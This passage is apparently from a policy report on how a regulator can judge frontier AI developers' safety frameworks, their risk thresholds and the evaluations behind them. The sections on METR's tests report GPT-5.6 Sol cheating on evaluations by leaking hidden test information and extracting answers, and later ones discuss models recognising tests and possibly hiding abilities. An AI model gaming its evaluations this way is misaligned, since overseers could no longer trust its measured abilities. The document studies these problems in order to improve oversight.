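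The scores describe the frameworks of 2025. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, from May 2025, which the company replaced with version 3 in February 2026. xAI also changed its framework in June 2026. The researchers left out a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" that Anthropic published in December 2025, because they found the older policy more comprehensive. A regulator enforcing Anthropic's legal commitments may therefore be working from a document they did not score.

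### What the scores show about thresholds

Overall scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The other columns give the results that bear most directly on thresholds.

| Developer | Overall | Risk tolerance | Thresholds defined in words | Thresholds defined in numbers | Commitment to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 7% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
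| G42 | 24% | 7% | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 22% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 7% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 13% | 25% | 10% | 50% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 3% | 10% | 0% | 25% |
| Magic | 11% | 9% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Naver | 10% | 3% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 3% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Every peer's best provision | 54% | 23% | 50% | 25% | 50% |

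For the last row, Stelling and colleagues took the highest score any developer achieved on each criterion and combined these scores with the usual weights. A developer that copied all its competitors' best provisions would score 54%, three times the median. This is useful to a regulator, because a developer can hardly call a commitment impossible when a competitor has already made it. But a competitor's promise doesn't prove that the commitment is feasible. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five with the most capable models, and such a company may find it easier to promise things it doesn't yet have to do.

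Copying peers' best provisions would help a developer much less with thresholds than with governance. A developer that copied them all would score 75% for governance but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, and no developer scored above 25% for numerical thresholds. According to the study, this is because AI developers could adopt the risk committees and auditors that banks and nuclear operators have long had, whereas methods for measuring and limiting AI risk may not exist yet.

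The overall score is also a poor guide to whether a framework's thresholds are measurable. Numerical thresholds make up about 2% of the total under the study's weights, and Meta ranked fourth despite scoring zero on them. The total is an even poorer guide to whether a framework will stay up to date, because none of the 65 criteria is devoted to how a developer revises its framework.

All twelve developers scored below 25% on risk tolerance. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but didn't say what probability of such a harm would be acceptable. xAI gave a figure for misuse (more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but none for loss of control. Google DeepMind wrote of a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. Stelling and colleagues' example of a complete tolerance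 is a less than 1% chance of more than $500 million in economic damage per year.

Without a figure like this, it is hard to show that a threshold is too high. In the invented trial described earlier, access to a model raised novices' success rate from 20% to 31%. If the same gain applied to real attempts and ten people a year tried to make a weapon, the model would add about one success a year. That would clearly break a promise to keep the yearly chance of such an attack below 1%, but a developer that had promised only to avoid "severe" risk could still argue that it had kept its word.

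Discretionary wording causes similar problems when a developer has to act. Ten of the twelve developers scored at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, so most have a procedure, but they keep discretion over the decision itself. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", so it could leave the system running without breaking its own rule. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leaders can decide without it and can accept whatever risk remains.

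Stelling and colleagues found marginal-risk clauses in the frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic, which let a developer relax its safeguards when other companies' models already pose comparable risk. To check whether the developer was entitled to do so, a regulator would need evidence about those other models too. A company that relaxes its safeguards also gives the others a reason to do the same.

Few frameworks give anyone independent the right to object. Eight developers scored 0% for having an executive in charge of the risk management process, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven scored 0% for internal audit. All twelve scored 0% for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. This makes vague thresholds worse, because the managers who want to release a model will often also decide what "meaningful" means.

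### Why other graders rank developers differently

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed a shorter list of seven criteria. Graders mark each criterion from A to F, using 21 more specific indicators as a guide.

| Question | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Would the framework keep risk acceptable if the company followed it? | Credibility (is there evidence that it would work?) and robustness (does it allow for error and change?) |
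| Will the company follow it? | Feasibility (how hard are the promises to keep?), compliance (does the company monitor and reward it?) and empowerment (do the responsible staff have resources and independence?) |
| Can outsiders check? | Transparency (are the promises clear, complete and explained?) and external scrutiny (do independent experts review them?) |

The rubric covers some things that the 65 criteria largely leave out. Under robustness, graders ask whether the company continually reviews its framework and updates it where appropriate. They also ask about budgets, incentives and staff skills, which a published text rarely shows. Alaga and colleagues therefore suggest audits, in which graders see confidential documents and interview staff. They also suggest two methods that need fewer resources, a survey of experts and a Delphi study. In a Delphi study, experts grade separately,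 discuss their reasons and may then change their grades.

Alaga and colleagues illustrated their rubric with hypothetical frameworks and graded no real ones, so their paper does not show that graders would agree. They expect some inconsistency, because qualities such as robustness are hard to measure and the middle grades are hard to tell apart. They also advise against a single overall grade, since a framework with an F for credibility and robustness would not deserve praise even with an A for everything else.

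The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index does give each company an overall grade, which news coverage tends to focus on. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic came first with only a C+. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Safety frameworks are one of the index's six domains, and the experts judged them under much the same four headings as Stelling's team. In that domain, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D.

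The two rankings of these five companies are almost the same. They differ only in the order of Meta and Google DeepMind, where Stelling and colleagues put Meta one percentage point ahead. That gap could be due to the scores for one criterion, the commitment to halt development, which carries about 3% of the total weight. Google DeepMind scored 10% on it and Meta scored 50%. If the assessors had also given Google DeepMind 50%, its total would have been 1.3 points higher.

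Another explanation from Stelling's team is that they graded only the frameworks. Meta had described its threat scenarios and monitoring more explicitly than Google DeepMind, which used more phrases that left it discretion. The Future of Life Institute's experts also saw model cards (the documents in which developers report on a new model), research papers, benchmark results and the companies' answers to a survey, so a company could earn credit for what it does as well as for what it has promised.

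An outsider can't easily trace the Future of Life Institute's grades back to the text of a framework. Each expert chose how to weight the evidence, and the individual grades are confidential. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D- for their safety frameworks although neither had published one. The institute attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation, but DeepSeek, which is subject to the same regulation and also had no framework, got an F.

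The advice that comes with the grades is more useful to a regulator than the grades themselves. The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and it told OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable. The experts already had version 3 of Anthropic's framework, so that version evidently had not solved the problem Stelling's team found in the old one.

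### Rewriting a threshold so that a test can settle it

A passage from Meta's framework, as Stelling and colleagues quote it, shows how much a developer would have to add to make a threshold measurable. Meta wants to prevent the automated takeover of a well-protected company network, among other outcomes. Its threshold applies if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out such an attack. Meta's example of the ability required is a model that can "reliably and successfully complete complex CTF challenges" and do so "at the level of a professional cyber expert". In a capture the flag (CTF) challenge, competitors break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag.

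Two competent assessors could test the same model and disagree about almost every term.

| Meta's wording | One assessor's reading | Another assessor's reading | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "uniquely enable" | No other AI model can do this | No existing tool of any kind can do this | Drop the comparison, or compare with the tools available on a fixed date |
| "reliably" | Solves most tasks at least once in several tries | Succeeds on nearly every try | A success rate over a set number of attempts |
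| "successfully complete" | Finds the flag, even with a hint | Finds the flag with no help at all | A rule on what counts as a success |
| "complex" | Hard for a student | Takes a professional a full day | A fixed set of tasks with recorded human solving times |
| "at the level of" | Solves as many tasks | Solves as many tasks in the same time | A stated measure of performance and a limit on time or cost |
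| "professional cyber expert" | Anyone employed to test security | One of the best specialists in the field | A described group of people who attempt the same tasks |

The passage also leaves out which tools the model may use and how much computing it may spend. A version with invented figures could read:

> A model reaches this threshold if it succeeds in at least 60% of its attempts at a fixed set of 40 unpublished capture-the-flag tasks. It makes five attempts at each task, with a listed set of software tools, no human help and at most $200 of computing per attempt. An attempt succeeds only if the model submits the correct flag. The 60% figure is the average success rate of ten security testers, each with at least five years' paid experience, who had eight hours per task.

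Suppose a model succeeds in 126 of its 200 attempts, or 63%. Under Meta's wording, one assessor could call the model unreliable because it fails more than a third of the time, while another could say it has reached the professionals' level because it does slightly better than they do. The new wording sets the threshold at 120 successes, so the model has crossed it and the developer has to act.

The more precise wording requires the developer to pay for the human trial, keep the tasks secret and replace them when they become too easy. The developer also loses the freedom to weigh other evidence, such as signs that a model with a low score is good at attacking real networks. The new wording doesn't show that 60% is the right level, or that solving these exercises is a good sign that a model can take over a company's network. But a regulator could now use evidence to argue about each of these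 points separately, instead of arguing about what "reliably" means.

Stelling and colleagues ask for the same precision about safeguards. A developer could promise, for instance, that fewer than 1% of attempts to get round a model's refusals will succeed. No developer scored above 10% for setting such numerical targets.

### How far a regulator can rely on the scores

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria test whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A developer could therefore score well for a clear threshold that is set too high to catch a dangerous model. To check whether a threshold is too high, a regulator needs evidence about the danger itself, which it won't find in the framework.

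Developers may also do more or less than they have written. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. Another company might take great care but publish little about it. Stelling and colleagues accept that they may have underrated such a company, but they argue that it should document its practices publicly. The AI Office is better placed than they were to judge what developers do, because it can demand the records behind a framework.

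The scoring also involves judgement, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. Some of the results also appear to be plain errors. The results table gives NVIDIA, Naver and Cohere 15% each for their risk thresholds overall, but that figure is a weighted average of three scores, none of which is above 10%, so it cannot be above 10% either. Correcting it would lower their totals by only about half a percentage point. The study's summary also praises Meta for defining its thresholds more clearly in numbers, although Meta scored 0% on exactly that criterion. A regulator should check the quotation behind a score before relying on it.

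Stelling and colleagues hold AI developers, which have had frameworks only since 2023, to the standards of industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which had decades to build up their safety practices, often by learning from accidents. A developer might call this unfair, and Stelling and colleagues agree that the low scores may be natural in such a young field. They call their benchmark aspirational and chose it because regulators, investors and the public may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries. They add that AI developers may not be able to learn from accidents as those industries did, since some of the harms could be irreversible. A developer could reach 54% by adopting its competitors' provisions, so closing much of the gap doesn't depend on new science.

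This is a good answer on governance, where the missing practices are old and well understood, but a weaker one on thresholds. A developer that copied the best risk tolerance provisions in the industry would still score only 23%, and the authors suspect that the methods for doing better don't exist yet. If a regulator gave a company a low mark for this, the mark would partly reflect the limits of current science.

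The EU's regulator can judge frameworks more fairly against the Code, which requires much less than the 65 criteria do. Stelling and colleagues note that their criteria resemble some of the Code's provisions and suggest that someone could match the two lists. Until that happens, a score of 18% doesn't show that a framework breaks the law, and the regulator could still fault a signatory that scored 54% if its tiers can't be measured.

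## Testing whether a threshold can be measured

A precisely worded threshold is useful only if a test can show whether a model has crossed it. Running such a test is often harder than writing the threshold. Two of the most experienced testing organisations have published results that would not show whether a model had crossed even a clear threshold, and one of them got three very different figures from testing a single model.

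### From a harm to a cut-off

A test score comes near the end of a chain of reasoning that begins with a harm the developer fears, such as criminals using its model to take over companies' computer networks.

| Step | In this example | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Criminals cripple large companies | The developer overlooks a more serious harm |
| Scenario | An attacker gets into a network and leaves the rest to the model | Real attackers work differently, for instance by deceiving staff |
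| Capability | The model can carry out a long attack without help | Attackers are held back by something else |
| Test | A simulated network | The simulation is easier or harder than a real network |
| Score | Share of runs in which the model takes over the network | There are too few runs, the model has too little computing power, or it cheats |
| Cut-off | Half of all runs | No evidence links this figure to the amount of harm |

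A mistake at any step makes the cut-off unreliable. Each step also needs its own kind of evidence. Police and security services know how criminals attack companies, network engineers can judge whether a simulation is realistic, and a statistician can judge whether the developer did enough runs.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has built a network of this kind, with about 20 machines according to The Decoder. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step simulated attack called "The Last Ones", which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The model starts without any passwords and has to steal them, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database.

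AISI concludes that a model that completes the simulated attack can take over small, weakly defended networks to which it already has access. AISI can't say whether the model could attack a well-defended network, because the simulation has no defenders and doesn't penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. A failure can also be misleading. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, failed to complete a second simulation focused on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary computing part, so the result provides little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

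### How many runs a percentage needs

The early version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed it in 6 of 10, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If a developer had set its threshold at "succeeds in at least half of attempts", ten runs would be too few to establish whether any of these models had crossed it, even though only the newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded that often.

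A model's success rate in ten runs may differ a lot from its rate over thousands. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, the range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The exact interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 runs, and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. Both intervals include 50%, so neither result shows whether the model has crossed the 50% threshold.

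These runs aren't enough to show that the newer version is better at this attack. If both versions had the same success rate of about one half, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about a quarter of the time. AISI's stronger evidence is that the newer version was the first model to complete the industrial simulation, which it did in 3 of 10 runs.

Suppose a model's underlying success rate is 60% and a regulator wants to show that it is above 50%. By the usual standards, the test should have at most a 5% chance of finding a difference when there isn't one, and an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 60%. The number of runs needed is then

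n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 190.

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two standards, and the square roots reflect how much results vary from run to run. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. Distinguishing a 55% success rate from 50% would take nearly 800 runs. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per run, so 190 runs could use 19 billion. Those runs would measure success on a single simulated network, and AISI has only two.

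A developer can avoid the statistics by defining the threshold as an observed count. The rewritten version of Meta's threshold did this by setting the line at 120 successes in 200 attempts. An outsider can easily check such a rule, but a model with an underlying success rate of exactly 60% would reach 120 only about half the time. To catch such a model reliably, the developer would have to set the trigger lower, as the EU Code's safety margin requires.

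### Three time horizons for one model

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that the time horizon is therefore not how long the model can keep running. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

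A time horizon seems well suited to a threshold because it is a single number in a familiar unit. It worked reasonably well for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model. METR estimated that model's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. If OpenAI had set a threshold of eight hours, METR could have said with some confidence that the model was below it.

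The method failed in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

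| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated; the estimate is far beyond the test's reliable range |

If the threshold were 24 hours, the model would be below it by METR's standard method and above it by the other two. The first two intervals also include 24 hours, so even an agreed rule on cheating wouldn't establish whether the model had crossed the threshold. The interval in the second row is so wide, with an upper end equivalent to more than five years of full-time work, because removing the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks.

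There is no clearly right way to score an attempt in which the model cheats. Counting it as a failure understates the model's ability if the model could have solved the task without cheating, but counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. METR adds that the amount of cheating can depend on the evaluators' instructions. A developer that states its threshold in hours should therefore decide how to score cheating before it sees the results.

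METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far beyond its competitors. The inference is reasonable, but it relies on scores that OpenAI supplied and on the assumption that the model is close to the trend, and a regulator would want to check both.

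### What a trial with novices can show

Many biological thresholds depend on how much a model helps people, which is best tested in trials with people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience tried to complete five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had their safety filters turned off.

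The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not significant.

Whether these results are precise enough to test a threshold depends on the threshold's wording. If a developer had set the cut-off at a gain of ten percentage points, the models would probably be below it, because a rough 95% interval runs from a loss of ten points to a gain of seven. If the threshold were "doubles a novice's chance of success", it would be unclear whether the models met it, because the interval that Hong and colleagues give for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes a doubling.

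Too few people succeeded for the trial to produce a clearer result. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual standards, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part.

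The invented developer's trial, with 100 novices in each group, has the same weakness. The confidence interval for its eleven-point gain runs from about one point worse to 23 points better. Even with a cut-off of ten points, the developer couldn't be confident that its model had crossed it.

A regulator could learn more from intermediate results. In the real trial, people with AI models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining the evidence from all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62. A developer would need fewer participants to measure a threshold based on progress through the steps, but it would have to explain why getting further matters when almost everyone still fails.

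The trial also weakens the case for thresholds based on exams. The models had done very well on biology benchmarks, yet participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. The trial does not prove that current models are safe, because it tested models from mid-2025 with users who had only four hours of training in using them. The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

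### A numerical threshold and a judged one

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a numerical threshold and one that depends on experts' judgement. The numerical threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress.

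Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as a doubling of the rate of progress in AI capabilities. The rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automated research, rather than extra staff or computing power, must also plausibly account for much of the doubling. If AI training normally becomes nine times more effective in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one, making training 9 × 9 = 81 times more effective.

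The threshold was unclear at first, even though it included a number. Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of policy changes that readers could have understood an earlier wording as a doubling of researchers' productivity. That would be a weaker condition, because doubling research effort doesn't necessarily double progress.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, its September 2026 model, concludes that the model did not cross the threshold. Anthropic scored the model at about 162 on its capabilities index, with an interval from 158 to 169. That score is above the long-run trend but roughly in line with progress since Mythos Preview, so Anthropic sees no sign of further acceleration.

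This comparison only partly answers the policy's question, because the policy's baseline is the rate of progress before AI contributed significantly. If AI had already sped up research by the time of Mythos Preview, a later model could stay on the recent trend even though progress was twice as fast as the older rate. Anthropic says its internal measures don't show a sustained doubling due to AI, but it removed many of them from the public version of its risk report. The AI Office could ask for those measures and for the ratio of the recent rate to the older one, with an uncertainty interval.

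The judged threshold, CB-2, concerns new chemical and biological weapons, and there is no score that determines whether a model has crossed it. A model crosses it if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need. The policy describes a team that might have millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates, experts who number perhaps a few hundred worldwide, and a weapon that could cause a disaster at least as bad as COVID-19.

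For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had evidence on both sides.

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Designing and predicting the properties of RNA sequences, compared with 57 skilled people | Average performance above the 75th percentile of the human participants; one of eight runs beat the best of them at prediction |
| Predicting whether altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble | Better than the reference software |
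| Experts' ratings of the model's help, from 0 to 4 | Median of 2 from biologists; one of three chemists gave it 0; no expert put it at the level of a world-leading expert |
| Teams of biologists using AI to protect crops from an engineered disease | Specialists scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell their work from that of generalists |

Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed CB-2. It cited the model's lack of original ideas, poor strategic judgement, misrepresentation of the scientific literature and mistakes that only an expert would notice. This decision didn't break the company's own rule, because it had always described its automated tests as necessary but not sufficient. Another competent panel could have given more weight to the generalists' success and reached the opposite verdict. Anthropic says it holds its conclusion "with some uncertainty", and it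 gave the model stronger safeguards than it had given weaker models.

Both thresholds require judgement, but a regulator can check the numerical one more thoroughly, by recalculating the rate of progress and disputing the baseline. For CB-2, it can ask only whether the experts were well chosen and whether Anthropic weighed their views fairly. Anthropic's judgements have legal consequences because it also applied the corresponding tier in the separate framework it uses to comply with the EU Code and California law.

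### Whether a test brings out a model's full ability

Any score also depends on elicitation. To compare models over time, AISI limits them to 2.5 million tokens on each of its shorter cyber tasks, and it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate their time horizons. On the simulated networks, it found models were still improving as they approached 100 million tokens. A threshold of success in "half of attempts" is therefore incomplete unless the developer says how much computing the model may use.

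Anthropic's tests show other ways to improve a model's performance. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 eight reports of earlier attempts at the RNA task and a much longer time limit, the model improved on every measure. When Anthropic reviewed the early record of its first policy, it found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, but it considered the risk low that it had seriously underestimated its models.

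Refusals can also hide an ability. For some of its biological tests, Anthropic used a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training, but even this version occasionally refused. It may also have been less capable at science than the released model, so using it to reduce refusals may have introduced a different error.

Small changes to a test can move a score across a cut-off. Anthropic updated the software for its virology exam and tested two older models with both versions. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful. With a cut-off at 0.57, however, Opus 5 would have exceeded it only on the old version and Mythos 5 only on the new one. Developers therefore need to rerun old models whenever they change a test.

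A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and could then hide a dangerous ability or behave better than usual. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment. AISI put an AI agent in a sealed-off computing environment, where it worked out the organisation's name and some of its research history. The experiment did not show that an agent would act on such information. Anthropic's monitoring found no cases of Mythos 5.1 deliberately underperforming.

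METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice. If tests find much less misbehavior in later models, those models may be safer, or they may have learned to avoid detection. METR argues that evaluators can't tell which from an ordinary test before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Finally, a test may be too easy to find a model's limit. The longest task in AISI's set would take an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so AISI couldn't tell how long a task must be before the model starts to fail. AISI also has few recorded human times for these long tasks, which makes the upper end of its scale the least certain. Anthropic has stopped running some of its automated tests of AI research because recent models beat the best human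 scores.

### Crossed, ruled out or neither

Showing that a model has a dangerous ability is easier than showing that it doesn't. One success without cheating in the 32-step attack proves that the model can complete it at least sometimes. But a model that fails all ten runs could still have an underlying success rate of up to about 31%, and better tools might raise it further. A test can therefore show that the model has crossed the threshold, show that it hasn't, or leave the question unsettled.

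Developers took the third outcome as a reason for caution in the biological weapons cases described earlier. One of those cases involved Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *System card* (2025).

As models improve, it becomes harder to rule out that they have crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that such decisions were "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with releasing the model but argued that Anthropic's process was breaking down and might not give the right answer for Opus 5. In July, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 had crossed neither CB-2 nor the threshold for AI research. An outsider would struggle to verify whether that was correct.

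Calling a result inconclusive can also let a developer set aside an inconvenient score. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range Anthropic associates with its second tier for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had probably become too easy and used simulated people. These are good reasons to distrust the test, but they don't show that the model is below the tier. The regulator should ask which safeguards the developer applies when a result is inconclusive, and whether it decided this beforehand.

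A framework could solve this by treating a model as above the threshold unless the test shows that it is below. Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate and the whole 95% confidence interval must fall below it. With ten runs, the developer could clear a model that succeeded once, because the interval would end at about 45%, but not one that succeeded twice, because the interval would reach 56%. With 100 runs, it could clear a model that succeeded 39 times. The developer would then have a reason to pay for more runs, whereas under a rule that requires proof of danger it would benefit from testing as little as possible.

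### The case against numbers

Numerical thresholds have drawbacks. A developer that must restrict any model that scores 60% has an incentive to get a score of 58%, and could do so by limiting the computing budget, choosing weaker tools or training the model to do worse on that test. A number can also look more exact than it is. Someone who sees "11.3 hours" in a headline won't know that the interval ran from 5 to 40. A threshold tied to a single test may also miss a danger that shows up elsewhere. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations it will use to determine whether a model has crossed its thresholds.

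Developers can manipulate a judgement as easily as a score, and they leave less evidence when they do. A company can choose sympathetic experts, emphasise a model's weaknesses or adopt a stricter meaning of "significant" after seeing the results. If it has committed to a number, a regulator can rerun the test with a larger budget and see whether the score rises sharply. The regulator can also use questions the developer has never seen, which makes training to the test harder. Anthropic's partner on the RNA task similarly kept the sequences unpublished so that models couldn't have learned the answers in training.

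False precision is easier to fix. AISI, for example, estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, and explains that this assumes 2.5 million tokens per task and applies only to tasks similar to AISI's own. Those conditions help a regulator interpret the figure. A threshold written in the same way, with an interval and a date for replacing the test, would avoid much of the false precision.

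Numbers are less useful for the rarest and worst dangers. Nobody can safely test whether a team could build and release a new weapon, so a developer has to measure something easier and judge how closely it relates to the real danger. The developer could still use a number to trigger stronger safeguards. For CB-2, it might promise to apply them if teams of generalists with the model do about as well as specialists in a set number of exercises. Experts could add further restrictions if they had other concerns, but the developer couldn't use a favourable opinion to ignore the result.

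### What to ask for beside a score

A regulator shouldn't accept a score by itself, whoever carried out the test. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop on embedded evaluations, in which outside experts work inside a company for an extended period, suggests how much more there is to see. It mentions models that only the company's staff use, training data, usage logs, monitoring systems and records of incidents. For any score that a developer uses to show that its model is below a threshold, the AI Office should request:

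- the reasoning that connects the harm to the cut-off, with evidence that the tested ability is what holds attackers back;
- the number of runs, the result of each one and the 95% interval, along with the developer's rule for an interval that includes the cut-off;
- the exact version of the model, its tools and instructions, and a chart of how the score changes with more computing;
- a record of cheating and refusals, with the score recalculated under each reasonable way of counting them;
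- any sign that the model recognised the test, and a comparison with its behaviour in ordinary use;
- the human results used for comparison, including how many people took part and how skilled they were;
- the number of tasks that the model still fails, which shows whether the test is hard enough to measure a better one;
- for a judged threshold, each expert's rating and reasons, including those of experts who disagreed;
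- a dated statement, written before the tests, of what result would have led the developer to decide that the model had crossed the line.

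## Comparing versions: how frameworks have changed

A score can show only whether a model has crossed the threshold in force on the day of the test. The developer may have raised that threshold a month earlier, or kept it but reduced what it promises to do once a model crosses it. To find out, a regulator has to compare the framework with the previous version.

Stelling and colleagues examined such revisions and concluded that some commitments appear to have weakened over time without clear justification. They add that outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has learned something or lowered its standards unless it records its changes and the reasons for them. The EU Code now requires signatories to keep a changelog with reasons, but because developers write it themselves, a regulator still has to check it against the old and new versions of the framework.

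### Lining up two versions

The regulator compares four parts of each version: the threshold, the safeguard attached to it, the people who decide whether a model has crossed it, and the condition under which the developer will pause. A developer can weaken its framework by changing any one of them. If the invented developer keeps its 70% threshold on the virology questions but changes "restrict access" to "consider restricting access", the threshold is as strict as before, but crossing it no longer requires the developer to restrict access. The regulator should read the developer's stated reason for the changes last, because a reader who starts with it may look only for the changes it mentions.

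Readers can practice comparing versions with METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, which sets two versions of an imaginary developer's framework side by side, one from August 2025 and one from November. In the later version, METR marks which passages come from the Code, which from California's law and which from neither, so a reader can see whether a deleted sentence was a legal requirement. Comparing only the headings can easily mislead a reader. In the August summary, the developer promises to apply safety margins under a heading on decision-making. The November summary no longer has that heading, but it includes the safety margins under the standards for evaluations.

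Some developers publish a redline, a copy of the new text with every change marked. Anthropic's policy page links to redlines for small revisions such as 2.2 and 3.1, but not for version 3.0, which changed far more. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic describes 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to a separate post for the details. For 3.0, a regulator would have to match up the old and new passages itself.

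### Anthropic's policy from version 2.2 to version 3.4

Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with version 3.0 in February 2026, then issued four more revisions by July.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold for basic weapons help** | "Significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Nearly the same wording, but only for chemical and biological weapons |
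| **Safeguard** | A defined standard called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), with stronger standards for more dangerous models | ASL-3 protections or better; for more dangerous abilities, company plans and recommendations to the whole industry |
| **Who decides** | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people, plus the board and a trust if comparison with competitors plays a major role |
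| **Pause condition** | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards, with an exception if competitors pose comparable risk | Delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if every close competitor has strong safeguards |

The pause condition changed the most. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. The marginal-risk clause in that version allowed an exception, but pausing was the default.

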